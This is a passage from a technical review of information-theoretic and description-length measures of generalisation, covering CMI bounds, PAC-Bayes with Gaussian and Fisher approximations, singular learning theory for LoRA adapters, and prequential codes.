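The cut-off learner has low CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that if a learner's output depends on only $k$ of the $n$ training examples, its CMI is at most $k\ln(2n)$ nats. The cut-off learner has $k = 1$, so with 10,000 examples its CMI is at most 9.9 nats and its expected gap is at most 0.045. For learners with no training error, they prove a sharper bound of $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$ on the expected error itself, which gives 0.003.

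For ordinary fine-tuning, the CMI is finite but often no more useful. If deterministic training gives different weights for every choice of examples from the pairs, the CMI is $n$ bits, and the bound is $\sqrt{2\ln 2} \approx 1.18$ for any number of examples. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define an evaluated version, which uses only the model's losses on the $2n$ examples and so ignores digits of the weights that don't affect those losses.

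Estimating the CMI also requires a second sample that was not used in training, as Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. A developer who has such a sample can simply measure the error on it instead.

### Learning problems that require a lot of information

A model can generalise well even when the mutual information is large. Three works make this precise for convex losses, where other methods already prove that learning succeeds. Suitably tuned gradient descent comes within about $1/\sqrt n$ of the best possible expected loss, whatever the number of weights, if the loss is convex in the weights, the gradients have bounded norm and the weights lie in a ball of fixed radius. The usual proof shows that changing one example changes the trained model only slightly.

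*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2023) uses one of the easiest problems of this type. Each data point $z$ has $d$ coordinates, each equal to $+1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, and the loss is the squared distance $\|w - z\|^2$. The best $w$ is the mean of the source. Suppose the learner returns the average of 100 points in a million dimensions, with signs chosen by fair coin flips. The expected gap is 0.02, as it would be in any number of dimensions. But each coordinate of the average reveals the number of plus signs in 100 flips, which has an entropy of about 4.4 bits, so the mutual information between the average and the data is about 4.4 million bits. It is this large because it counts each coordinate's bits in full, even though each coordinate has a weight of only one in a million in the loss.

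Rounding the average coarsely would remove many of these bits, but Livni proved that no learner can avoid the dependence on $d$. If a learner reaches an expected excess loss of $\varepsilon$ from $m$ examples for every source, then for some source its mutual information is at least of order $d/(\varepsilon^5m^6)$, up to logarithmic factors. The proof treats each coordinate of the output as an estimate of that coordinate's unknown bias. A "fingerprinting lemma" from privacy research shows that an estimate better than a fixed guess must correlate with the sampled values. Livni then proves that such a correlation requires a minimum amount of information, and sums these minimums over the coordinates.

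This result also covers noisy learners. Livni concludes that added noise either ruins training or is too small to remove enough information. The bound of Pensia and colleagues does not contradict this, because the noise that keeps their information bound independent of $d$ also prevents accurate learning when $d$ is large.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) shows that the information must come from many examples. Mutual information alone can't establish this, since one point in a million dimensions can hold a million bits, so the paper uses the CMI, to which each example contributes at most one bit. The data are of the same kind as before, with the linear loss $-w \cdot z$. In sufficiently many dimensions, every learner with excess loss $\varepsilon$ has a CMI of at least order $1/\varepsilon^2$ for some source. The best learners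 need only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so a learner that uses no more data than necessary must reveal a constant fraction of its coin flips. Its CMI bound then stays at a constant however small $\varepsilon$ becomes. This answered Livni's open question of whether the CMI could do better than the mutual information here.

Attias and colleagues also show that this information identifies individual training examples. They construct an adversary that recognises a constant fraction of the training set and rarely mistakes a fresh example for a training example. For example, the inner product between the average of 100 training points and a single point is about 0.01 if the point was in the training set and about 0 if it is fresh, with random variation of about 0.0001 in both cases. Anyone who has the average can therefore tell training points from fresh ones almost without error, although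 the generalisation gap is only 0.02. So a small gap is not evidence that publishing the weights is safe for the people in the dataset.

A learner with more data than it needs can keep the CMI low by ignoring most of the data. If 100 examples are enough, training on a random 100 out of 10,000 limits the CMI to 100 bits and the bound to 0.12. Such subsampling matches the lower bound of Attias and colleagues up to constants and logarithmic factors, but few developers would discard 99% of their data to improve a guarantee.

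Haghifam and colleagues had earlier built a problem specifically for gradient descent, which also defeats noise added on paper. Every coordinate of every example is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is

$$f(w,z) = \sum_i z_iw_i^2 + \lambda\,w\cdot z + \max\big(\max_i w_i,\,0\big),$$

with a very small $\lambda$. They call a coordinate "bad" if it is 0 in all the training examples. For $n$ examples they use $2n^2$ steps of gradient descent and so many coordinates that about $1.5n^2$ of them are bad. For ten examples, this recipe gives 200 steps and 153,600 coordinates, of which about 150 are bad.

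Gradient descent starts from zero weights. In a good coordinate, the squared term keeps the weight close to zero. A bad coordinate has no such term, and the last part of the loss pushes its weight away from zero by one full step, so the trained weights show which coordinates are bad. Someone who sees a pair of examples can rule out as training data any example with a 1 in a bad coordinate. A fresh example almost certainly has such a 1, because the chance that it is 0 in 150 given coordinates is $2^{-150}$. So the CMI grows in proportion to $n$, and the mutual information at least as fast as $n^3$. The gap is still of order $1/\sqrt n$, because the trained weights stay so close to zero that the loss on any example is small.

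Noise added only in the analysis would have to hide which coordinates are bad. The expected loss contains half the squared norm of the weights, so noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates raises it by about $\sigma^2d/2$. Because $d$ grows exponentially with $n$, the noise must be exponentially small to leave the loss nearly unchanged, which makes it too small to hide the bad coordinates. Haghifam and colleagues proved that no amount of this noise gives a bound that shrinks as $n$ grows, and they take this as a reason to doubt that equal noise in all directions can explain stochastic gradient descent in deep learning. PAC-Bayes bounds and evaluated CMI also fail on their construction.

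That may go further than the proof does. All three results concern the worst source of data for a given learner, and the last construction needs exponentially many weights. They show that these bounds fail to explain good generalisation in some problems, but the bounds may still work for a particular model and dataset. The average of 100 points is probably the most relevant case for fine-tuning, because it is an ordinary learner with far more weights than examples.

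### Discarding information that the loss ignores

Most of the recent replies try to measure less of the information. *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) combines random projection to fewer dimensions with rounding. This could help because, in Livni's problem, almost all of the 4.4 million bits describe single coordinates that barely affect the loss. A low-dimensional summary can discard those bits and change the loss only slightly. The analyst then adds that change to the bound, as with noise that is added only in the analysis.

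Another option is to keep only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples of each pair. This low-dimensional quantity avoids the problem of irrelevant digits, but *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) finds a tradeoff between accuracy and information here too.

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) uses the shape of the loss around the trained weights. A flat loss allows more noise in the weights for the same change in predictions, so the relevant information depends on the curvature. The paper reports that its technique can overcome the known failures on convex problems. It also proposes a replacement for the CMI that goes to zero as the model's error does. That result requires training to come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss, and the paper calls it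 "still partial and preliminary".

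## Curvature around trained weights as a measure of stored information

The bounds in the previous two sections mostly put the same noise on every weight. Another approach measures the information in each weight by how much noise that weight tolerates. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) built a training method on this idea, and Achille and colleagues later turned it into a general definition. The definition requires only one dataset and one training run, which makes it attractive for fine-tuning.

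### A price on information

Let $L(w)$ be the training loss summed over the $n$ examples, in nats. For a prior $P$ and a posterior $Q$, the definition starts from the cost

$$C_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how many nats of extra loss are worth accepting to shorten the description of the weights by one nat. The information in the weights at level $\beta$ is the KL divergence of the posterior that minimises this cost. At $\beta = 1$ the cost is Hinton and van Camp's code length for the labels and weights together. Raising $\beta$ favours less precisely specified weights and a higher loss, so the definition gives a curve rather than a single number. Achille and colleagues are more interested in the shape of that curve than in its value at any one $\beta$.

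Since nobody can compute the ideal prior from one dataset, practical calculations use a Gaussian.

### The best Gaussian posterior

Take the prior $N(0, \lambda^2I)$ and a posterior $N(w^*, \Sigma)$ centred on a minimum $w^*$ of the loss. For small $\beta$ the posterior is narrow, so a second-order expansion of the loss should be accurate across its width. The first-order term vanishes at a minimum, which leaves

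$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L(w)] \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma),$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. In the Gaussian KL formula, only $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/\lambda^2 - \tfrac12\ln\det\Sigma$ depends on $\Sigma$. Setting the derivative of the whole cost to zero gives

$$\tfrac12 H + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\Big(\frac{I}{\lambda^2} - \Sigma^{-1}\Big) = 0, \qquad \Sigma^* = \beta\Big(H + \frac{\beta}{\lambda^2}I\Big)^{-1}.$$

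*Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* instead gives $\frac{\beta}{2}\big(H + \frac{\beta}{2\lambda^2}I\big)^{-1}$, which is the expression above with $2H$ in place of $H$, because the proof omits the factor of one half in the Taylor expansion. Achille and colleagues' companion paper on learning tasks keeps the factor and obtains the expression above.

Let $h_i$ be the eigenvalues of $H$, and let $u_i = \lambda^2h_i/\beta$, which compares the curvature in each direction with the precision of the prior. Substituting $\Sigma^*$ into the Gaussian KL formula turns the ratio of volumes into $\ln\det(I + \lambda^2H/\beta)$, and the result is

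$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|w^*\|^2}{2\lambda^2} + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^k\Big[\ln(1+u_i) - \frac{u_i}{1+u_i}\Big].$$

For fine-tuning, the prior's centre moves to the pretrained weights and $\|\Delta\|^2$ replaces $\|w^*\|^2$.

In the first section's example, a weight with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 moved by 0.05. Suppose the curvature of the summed loss is 10,000. At $\beta = 1$ this gives $u = 100$, a posterior standard deviation of 0.01 and a KL divergence of 1.94 nats, in line with the earlier figure. At $\beta = 10$ the posterior standard deviation triples to 0.03, the KL divergence falls to 0.87 nats and the expected loss rises by about 4 nats. Excluding the term for its movement, a weight with a curvature of 1 would add only 0.00002 nats at $\beta = 1$.

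The noise raises the expected loss by $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i u_i/(1+u_i)$. At $\beta = 1$ this increase cancels the second part of the sum, so the loss increase and the KL add up to $\frac12\sum_i\ln(1+u_i)$ plus the movement term. For linear regression with Gaussian noise, the logarithmic sum exactly equals the mutual information derived earlier.

### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

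The Hessian can have negative eigenvalues if training stopped short of a minimum. The quadratic approximation then decreases without limit as the noise grows, so the formula no longer applies. The Fisher information matrix $F$ never has negative eigenvalues. It is the average outer product of the log-probability gradient with itself, taken over the training inputs and over labels drawn from the model's predictions. For the usual classification loss, the Hessian is $nF$ plus a remainder, which is the sum of each prediction error times the second derivative of the corresponding output.

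The remainder is zero if the outputs are linear in the weights. Achille and colleagues argue that it is also small in a well-trained network, because a network that gets almost every training example right has prediction errors close to zero. But the remainder can stay large relative to the Fisher part, because both shrink as the model grows more confident. For a yes-or-no example that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the Fisher part is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and the remainder to $1-p$. With a moderate $\lambda$, this has little effect, since a direction with $u_i$ near zero contributes little with or without the remainder. With a very wide prior, the logarithm is sensitive to relative differences, so the substitution can change the result considerably.

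The training labels affect $F$ only through the trained weights. Even so, in experiments by Achille and colleagues, $F$ behaved roughly as a measure of learned content should. Its log-determinant grew as a small network learned a more complicated boundary between two classes, and its trace was larger for a ResNet-18 trained on more of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

### The Gaussian is a code

Achille and colleagues call the Gaussian a choice of code, which distinguishes it from two other distributions over the weights. One is the spread of final weights produced by the randomness of training, which they describe as "anisotropic, non-Gaussian and largely out of our control". The other is the distribution given by Bayes' rule. The analyst chooses the posterior $Q$ in the definition after training, whatever the optimiser was, and Achille and colleagues compare this to choosing a unit of measurement.

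Whatever the choice, the analyst has to measure the loss of the noisy network directly to get a valid code length or PAC-Bayes bound. Taking that loss from the quadratic approximation gives only an estimate, which can be too low.

### True and random labels

Achille and Soatto analyse memorisation through the information that the weights hold about the labels beyond the pattern that generated them. Learning the pattern takes a fixed amount of information, while memorising labels takes an amount proportional to the number of examples. Memorising random labels adds at least one nat to the weights for each nat it removes from the loss, or at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats per label when there are ten classes. This lowers the objective $C_\beta$ if $\beta < 1$ and raises it if $\beta > 1$, so a network trained on $C_\beta$ should switch abruptly from memorising all the random labels to memorising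 none as $\beta$ rises past 1.

To test this, they needed a KL divergence they could minimise during training. They multiplied each weight by log-normal noise with parameter $\alpha_i$ and chose a prior with density proportional to $1/|w|$, which gives equal mass to every order of magnitude. The divergence is $-\frac12\sum_i\ln\alpha_i$ plus a constant. The constant is arbitrary because the prior has infinite total mass and so cannot be normalised.

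A small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels did switch sharply near $\beta = 1$, for training sets of various sizes. Three different architectures, each trained on 10,000 images, all switched at a similar value slightly below 1, as expected if the computed KL somewhat exceeds the true information, since the KL then rises by more than one nat for each nat the network memorises. With the true labels, the network could still fit the data over a large range of $\beta$ above 1 without much overfitting, because learning a shared pattern lowers the loss by more nats than it takes to describe the pattern.

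They also replaced a growing share of 30,000 labels with random ones and trained at $\beta = 0.1$, where the network can memorise. The measured information rose with the share of random labels and was about 3 nats per example higher when all of them were random. This increase is close to 2.30 nats. The arbitrary constant cancels because the figure is a difference between runs of the same network. Dziugaite and Roy's Gaussian calculation gave more than five times the information content of its random labels, but that was an absolute value, not a difference.

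The switching point depends on the code. In the companion paper, Achille and colleagues used Gaussian distributions instead. Random-label datasets of 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000 images still switched at about the same $\beta$ (the penalty per nat), but that value was no longer 1, which they attribute to the prior. Among real datasets, networks could fit MNIST at a much higher $\beta$ than CIFAR-100, as expected.

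Achille and Soatto found that the information stored in the weights tracked overfitting better than the number of weights did. Test error on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they widened the network. When they varied $\beta$, the error was high when the weights stored too little or too much information, and lower in between.

The companion paper applies the definition to fine-tuning. It defines the distance from one task to another as the information needed for both tasks together minus the information needed for the first. By this measure, going from CIFAR-100 to MNIST is easier than the reverse. But a small distance does not guarantee that fine-tuning will work. Achille and colleagues cite a case in which a network trained on slightly blurred images could not learn the same task on sharp ones, although the two tasks are almost identical.

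### A model with one parameter

The Gaussian calculation gives an upper bound on average. Achille and colleagues built a model small enough to measure how loose that bound is. Each dataset has 100 numbers drawn from $N(\mu, 1)$, with $\mu$ drawn uniformly from $-1$ to 1. The model predicts the mean as $\phi(\theta)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed wiggly function of the single weight $\theta$. Many values of $\theta$ give the same prediction, but some lie in sharp minima and others in flat ones, as in a deep network. By training on many datasets, they estimated the average posterior and from it the mutual information between the noisy weight and the data.

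The mutual information was about 4 nats. With the best Gaussian prior, they report between 4,000 and 5,000.

The KL divergence to a Gaussian prior can exceed the mutual information when trained weights cluster around separate values. Suppose a weight always ends near $-1$ or near $+1$, equally often, depending on the data, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.01. The weight then carries 0.69 nats of information about the dataset, enough to tell which of two kinds it was. The best Gaussian prior has to cover both peaks and everything between them, so its standard deviation is about 1 and the KL divergence is 4.6 nats.

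The size of the reported gap is harder to accept. For a single weight and the best Gaussian prior, the average KL divergence equals the average of $\ln(\lambda/s)$, where $\lambda$ and $s$ are the standard deviations of the prior and posterior. A value of 4,000 nats would require a prior about $e^{4000}$ times as wide as the posterior, but the largest double-precision number is about $e^{709}$. Either the calculation included a step that the paper does not describe, or the figure is wrong. The experiment is decent evidence that a Gaussian prior gives a loose bound when the minima are scattered, but not that the bound is a thousand times too large.

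Achille and colleagues also changed the batch size. Smaller batches make training noisier, which steered the weights towards flatter minima and lowered the Fisher-based measure. The mutual information also fell, which they explain with an approximation that needs no prior. In this approximation, the information depends on how far the final weights move when the data change, relative to the width of the posterior.

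In a small experiment, they pretrained a network on the MNIST digits 2 to 9 and fine-tuned it to tell 0 from 1. They then replaced one example and repeated the fine-tuning with the same random seed. The final weights of the two runs were close together relative to the width of the minimum, which suggests that the network had not memorised that example. However, the approximation assumes that the weights nearly identify the dataset, so it is least reliable when the weights hold little information, the case that matters most for generalisation.

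### Degenerate minima

A Gaussian posterior fits a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but at many minima it doesn't. For example, suppose a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, predicts $abx$ for an input $x$, and the correct prediction is always 0. In suitable units, the expected loss per example exceeds its minimum by $(ab)^2$. This is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minima form a cross.

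The $(k/2)\log n$ rule gives $\log n$ for the two weights, but the Hessian formula gives different answers at different minima. On an arm of the cross, such as at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, one eigenvalue is $2n$ and the other is zero, so the information grows as $\frac12\log n$. At the centre both eigenvalues are zero, so the best Gaussian there is the prior, and the formula gives no information and no extra loss for any number of examples. The actual expected loss under that prior is $n$ nats when $\lambda = 1$.

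The correct total is known. At $\beta = 1$, with $Q$ free to be any distribution, the smallest possible value of $C_\beta$ is

$$-\ln\int e^{-L(w)}P(w)\,dw,$$

which follows from the change of measure in the PAC-Bayes proof. Statisticians call this the free energy. No Gaussian can beat it if the analyst computes its loss correctly. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate minima, shows that it grows as

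$$L(w_0) + \kappa\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1),$$

where $w_0$ here is a best setting of the weights. The number $\kappa$ is the learning coefficient (usually written $\lambda$) and $m$ is its multiplicity. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) presents the formula as a generalisation of the Laplace approximation, which covers only regular models.

Both $\kappa$ and $m$ come from the share of the prior with excess loss below $\varepsilon$, which shrinks like $\varepsilon^\kappa(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$ as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $n$ examples, we can distinguish losses that differ by about $1/n$, and the negative logarithm of the share at $\varepsilon = 1/n$ gives the formula. In a regular model, the region with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ is an ellipsoid with radii proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\kappa = k/2$ and $m = 1$. *A note on the learning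 coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) requires the single, non-degenerate minimum of a regular model, and also requires that the true parameter lie in the interior of the allowed set and have positive prior density.

For $(ab)^2$ and a uniform prior on the square from $-1$ to 1, the share is exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon\,(1 + \frac12\ln\frac1\varepsilon)$. The cost is therefore

$$\tfrac12\ln n - \ln\big(1 + \tfrac12\ln n\big),$$

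which grows as $\frac12\log n - \log\log n$, so $\kappa = \frac12$ and $m = 2$. With 10,000 examples this is 2.9 nats. A regular model with loss $a^2 + b^2$ and the same prior would need 9.5. A Gaussian placed on an arm finds the right leading term but misses the $\log\log n$ discount, which comes from the region around the crossing.

### The same symmetry in LoRA

The two-weight model is the smallest LoRA adapter, with rank 1 and a matrix of one entry. Larger adapters have the same structure. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) lists deep networks and reduced-rank regression among the models for which the Laplace approximation is invalid. Reduced-rank regression is linear regression whose coefficients form a product $BA$, so it is LoRA without the surrounding network. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) shows that, under a non-degeneracy condition, LoRA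 has the same learning coefficient as reduced-rank regression. In general the coefficient also depends on the pretrained network, because the network determines which changes to the adapted matrix affect the model's predictions on the data.

For the rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, half the parameter count is 65,536. Replacing $B$ and $A$ with $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ leaves the update unchanged, so 256 directions are redundant, one for each entry of the 16 by 16 matrix $G$. If the correct update has rank 16, the learning coefficient is $(131{,}072 - 256)/2 = 65{,}408$, a reduction of only 0.2%. If the correct update is zero, the formula for reduced-rank regression gives 32,736, about half, so unused rank lowers the coefficient much more than the symmetry does. Both values apply in the limit where examples far outnumber weights, which fine-tuning rarely approaches.

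The symmetry does more damage to the KL divergence, because the value depends on how an update happens to be split between the two factors. Suppose the correct product is $ab = 0.01$, the summed loss is $n(ab - 0.01)^2$ with $n = 10{,}000$, and $\lambda = \beta = 1$. The Gaussian formula gives:

| $b$ | $a$ | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57 |

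The weights in all three rows give identical predictions. The lowest value is the least trustworthy because the minima lie along a curve, while the Gaussian is wide along a straight line. At $a = b = 0.1$, the quadratic approximation predicts an extra loss of half a nat, but the actual expected loss is about 7,500 nats.

The split affects the value of a PAC-Bayes bound but not its validity. The KL divergence therefore depends on more than the update. *Bayesian Low-Rank Factorization for Robust Model Adaptation* (2025), which presents a method for adapting the speech model Whisper, uses a prior with a standard deviation of 0.01 for every entry of $A$ and $B$, and starts the entries of $B$ at zero with a standard deviation of $e^{-50}$. By the Gaussian formula, each entry of $B$ then has a KL divergence of 44.9 nats before training begins.

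One remedy is to make the noise proportional to the weight. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) points out that multiplicative noise keeps the same ratio of noise to signal when a column of $B$ is multiplied by a number and the matching row of $A$ is divided by it. Achille and Soatto's noise also has this property, and their prior treats all scales alike, so it no longer matters how the scale is split between $B$ and $A$. The drawback is the arbitrary constant. The effect of independent noise still depends on how $G$ mixes the ranks. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* uses that dependence to pick a preferred basis and discard ranks the adapter does not need, which is useful for pruning but does not determine how much information the update holds.

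Another option is to treat only one factor as random, as *BaLoRA* (2026) does with $A$. The layer's output is then exactly Gaussian for a given input. As with *BLoB*, a KL divergence over $A$ alone leaves out any information stored in $B$.

### A description length for singular models

The volume that defines the learning coefficient can also define a code, without any Gaussian. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct one in which the sender transmits a probability distribution instead of a point in weight space. Sender and receiver agree on a finite list of distributions, such that everything the model can express lies within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ of some entry. The codeword for an entry has length

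$$\log\frac{\text{volume of all weight settings}}{\text{volume of settings within }\varepsilon\text{ of the entry}},$$

so a distribution that many settings of the weights can produce gets a short codeword. The sender then encodes the data with the chosen distribution. A finer list makes the codewords longer, and a coarser one makes the data more expensive. The best compromise is $\varepsilon$ of order $1/n$.

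They prove that the total exceeds the length of the ideal code, which is built from the true source, by $\kappa\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a bounded term. For the cross-shaped minimum, the first two terms are $\frac12\log n - \log\log n$. Rescaling $A$ and $B$ by a fixed amount changes only the bounded term. The proof assumes independent examples and a model that can represent the source exactly.

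The difficulty is computing $\kappa$. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) finds it exactly for models with two parameters. For larger models, researchers estimate a local version around the trained weights $w^*$, which *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) develops as a measure of complexity. They sample nearby weights with density proportional to

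$$\exp\big(-t\bar L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\big),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss, and multiply the average rise in $\bar L$ by $t$. For an exactly quadratic loss with curvatures $c_i$, the result is $\frac12\sum_i tc_i/(tc_i+\gamma)$. This is half an effective dimension of the kind defined for linear regression, with $\gamma$ as the prior's precision.

Urdshals and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text in the same order, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At a series of checkpoints, they also rounded the weights to $n_q$ levels and found the smallest $n_q$ that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 nats per token. Over long stretches of training, this minimum rose linearly with the estimated coefficient, with $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

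Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave less tidy results. When low-rank matrices replaced the weight matrices, compressibility mostly fell as the coefficient rose, but the relationship flattened late in the largest model's training. Adding noise proportional to each weight produced the expected trend, while adding equal-sized noise to every weight did not clearly do so. The curves for removing attention heads were too irregular to use.

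The straight lines are weaker evidence than their $R^2$ suggests. In most of the models, the coefficient and the critical $n_q$ both rise steadily during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Plotting $n_q$ against the training step gives curves of much the same shape. A rise of 0.5 nats is also large, since it cuts the typical probability of the correct token by about 40%. Finally, the theoretical argument predicts a linear relationship for the logarithm of $n_q$, but the lines were fitted to $n_q$ itself.

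The absolute values are a bigger problem. The estimated coefficients are in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. With a coefficient of 500 and a hundred million training sequences, $\kappa\ln n$ is about 9,200 nats, or 1.7 kilobytes, which is far too little to hold what a language model has learned. The sampling settings probably explain part of this. Urdshals and colleagues used $t = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$, so in the quadratic case a direction adds little to the estimate unless its curvature is around 10 or more. For models with at least a billion weights, they ran only 100 sampling steps per chain, so the chains had little chance to explore the flat directions.

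They reply that errors of this kind may cancel when they compare checkpoints of one model under the same settings. This is a reasonable hope for tracking training, but it doesn't provide a number of bits to use in a generalisation bound. They also state that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from fine-tuning. The free-energy formula describes Bayesian learning, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as a central open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds.

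### Limits at scale

Even where minima are regular, a large model requires the diagonal or Kronecker-factored approximations introduced earlier. According to *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), the calculation is computationally demanding even with Kronecker factors. Approximations that are good enough for uncertainty estimates can also badly distort a measurement of information in nats.

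Keeping only the diagonal is equivalent to giving each weight independent noise. The code is still valid but wasteful when weights act together. Suppose the predictions depend only on the sum of 1,000 weights, each with $u = 100$ on its own. Then only one direction matters. Excluding movement, the full formula gives 5.3 nats, while the diagonal version gives about 1,800 because it counts the same sensitivity 1,000 times. Similar waste may contribute to the poor results of Gaussian codes for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

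Kronecker factors keep some of the correlations but can introduce sensitive directions that the true Fisher matrix lacks. For 5,000 yes-or-no examples, the true matrix has at most 5,000 non-zero eigenvalues, while the Kronecker approximation for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix can have 16.8 million. If all 5,000 true directions have $u = 100$, the KL divergence is about 9,100 nats, and the sum of KL and extra loss at $\beta = 1$ is 11,500. In the extreme case where the approximation spreads the same total curvature evenly over all 16.8 million directions, the KL falls to 3,600 nats and the sum rises to 246,000. The approximation can therefore give a value that is too low or too high, depending on which quantity the analyst reports.

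For a small dataset, the analyst can avoid this with the shortcut used for the neural tangent kernel, working with suitably weighted inner products between the examples' gradients. With 5,000 yes-or-no examples, the matrix of inner products has 5,000 rows. The matrix is much larger for fine-tuning on ordinary text, because every token is a separate prediction over the whole vocabulary.

Small errors per weight also add up. Overestimating the curvature by a factor of two adds about 0.35 nats in a sharp direction. If an approximation treats all 40 million weights of an adapter as sharp, this error totals about 14 million nats, whereas 5,000 yes-or-no labels contain at most 3,466 nats. A misprint in the KL divergence formula in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, which has $-k$ where the derivation gives $-k/2$, changes the result by 20 million nats for the same adapter.

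The width of the prior has a similar effect. Increasing $\lambda$ tenfold adds about 2.3 nats for every sharp direction, so the KL divergence grows without limit as the prior becomes less informative. Achille and colleagues note that the best posterior still converges in that limit but the generalisation bounds become vacuous. Achille and Soatto acknowledge the same about their own prior.

The constant does not affect comparisons between two runs of the same network with the same prior, such as the one that gives 3 nats per random label. An absolute value requires a proper prior. Achille and Soatto point to a proper version of their prior developed by other researchers. For a Gaussian prior, Dziugaite and Roy's grid of variances also works.

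## Code lengths read from the training run: image classifiers and fine-tuned language models

The codes in the previous section describe the trained model, either as a noisy point in weight space or as an entry in a list of distributions. In a prequential code (from "predictive" and "sequential"), the sender transmits only the labels, and the receiver obtains the trained weights by repeating the training. The code length is a sum of losses that a developer can record during training, so it requires neither a prior over weights nor a Gaussian.

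### Sending the labels without the weights

The sender and receiver start with the same inputs, initial weights and training recipe, including the random seed. They divide the labels into blocks. The sender encodes the first block with the initial model, or with a code that treats all labels as equally likely. Both then train on that block and get identical weights. The sender encodes the second block, and the receiver decodes it, using the new model's predictions. Both then train again on all the labels sent so far, and they repeat the process for each remaining block. After the last block, the receiver has all the labels and can compute the final weights.

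If $w_t$ are the weights after training on the first $t$ of $K$ blocks, and $B_{t+1}$ is the next block, the total length is

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\ \sum_{i\in B_{t+1}} -\log p(y_i\,|\,x_i, w_t).$$

For example, take a model whose only weight is its estimate of how often the answer is "yes". After $j$ labels, of which $a$ were "yes", it gives "yes" a probability of $(a+1)/(j+2)$. If four labels arrive one at a time, all "yes", the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Encoding the labels takes 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 bits, or 2.32 bits in total, compared with 4 bits without a model. If the last label is "no" instead, that label alone takes 2.32 bits, and the total rises to 4.32 bits, more than the 4 bits needed without a model.

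Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, 2025) describe the prequential length as the area under a learning curve that plots the bits needed to encode each label against the number of labels already seen, so a learner that generalises from few examples produces a short code. They also point out that a complete description of the data would have to include the learning algorithm. In fine-tuning, this algorithm includes the pretrained weights, which need not be sent because the sender and receiver already have them.

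Their main result is that a language model's ordinary training loss is a prequential code length. When a model reads a series of examples in its context, it predicts each one from those before it. Its summed loss is the length of a code in which the model learns from its context without changing its weights.

### Shorter codes than a Gaussian over the weights

Dawid introduced prequential analysis to statistics in 1984. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the prequential code to deep networks and compared it with codes that describe the weights. The table gives the code length of the training labels, including any description of the model, for a receiver who already has the images.

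| Code | MNIST (kilobits) | CIFAR-10 (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Weights stored as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Gaussian over the weights | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per MNIST label, and the network that achieves this classifies 99.5% of the test images correctly. Hinton and van Camp proposed the Gaussian code, which has a separate mean and variance for each weight. Blier and Ollivier trained networks to minimise the Gaussian code's length, so they did not expect it to be five times as long as the prequential code, which nobody had optimised.

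Classical theory does not predict such a difference. For regular models with $k$ parameters and enough data, both kinds of code exceed the entropy of the labels by about $(k/2)\log n$, the same growth as in linear regression. Deep networks satisfy none of the assumptions behind that result.

The length of the Gaussian code equals the length of an ideal Bayesian code plus the KL divergence of the Gaussian from the exact Bayesian posterior. Blier and Ollivier therefore suggest three possible causes of a long Gaussian code. The optimisation may have failed to find the best Gaussian, even the best Gaussian may be far from the exact posterior, or the ideal Bayesian code may itself be long. They doubt that the prior is the cause, because changing its variance made little difference, but they leave the question open.

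Part of the answer is probably that a Gaussian fits the posterior poorly, because of the degenerate minima described in the previous section. A Gaussian code has to specify one region of weight space, even if many others would give the same predictions. The prequential code depends only on predictions, so equivalent settings of the weights add nothing to its length. The choice of network also contributes to the difference, because Blier and Ollivier report the best network for each code, and the Gaussian code was shortest for small networks, which were also less accurate.

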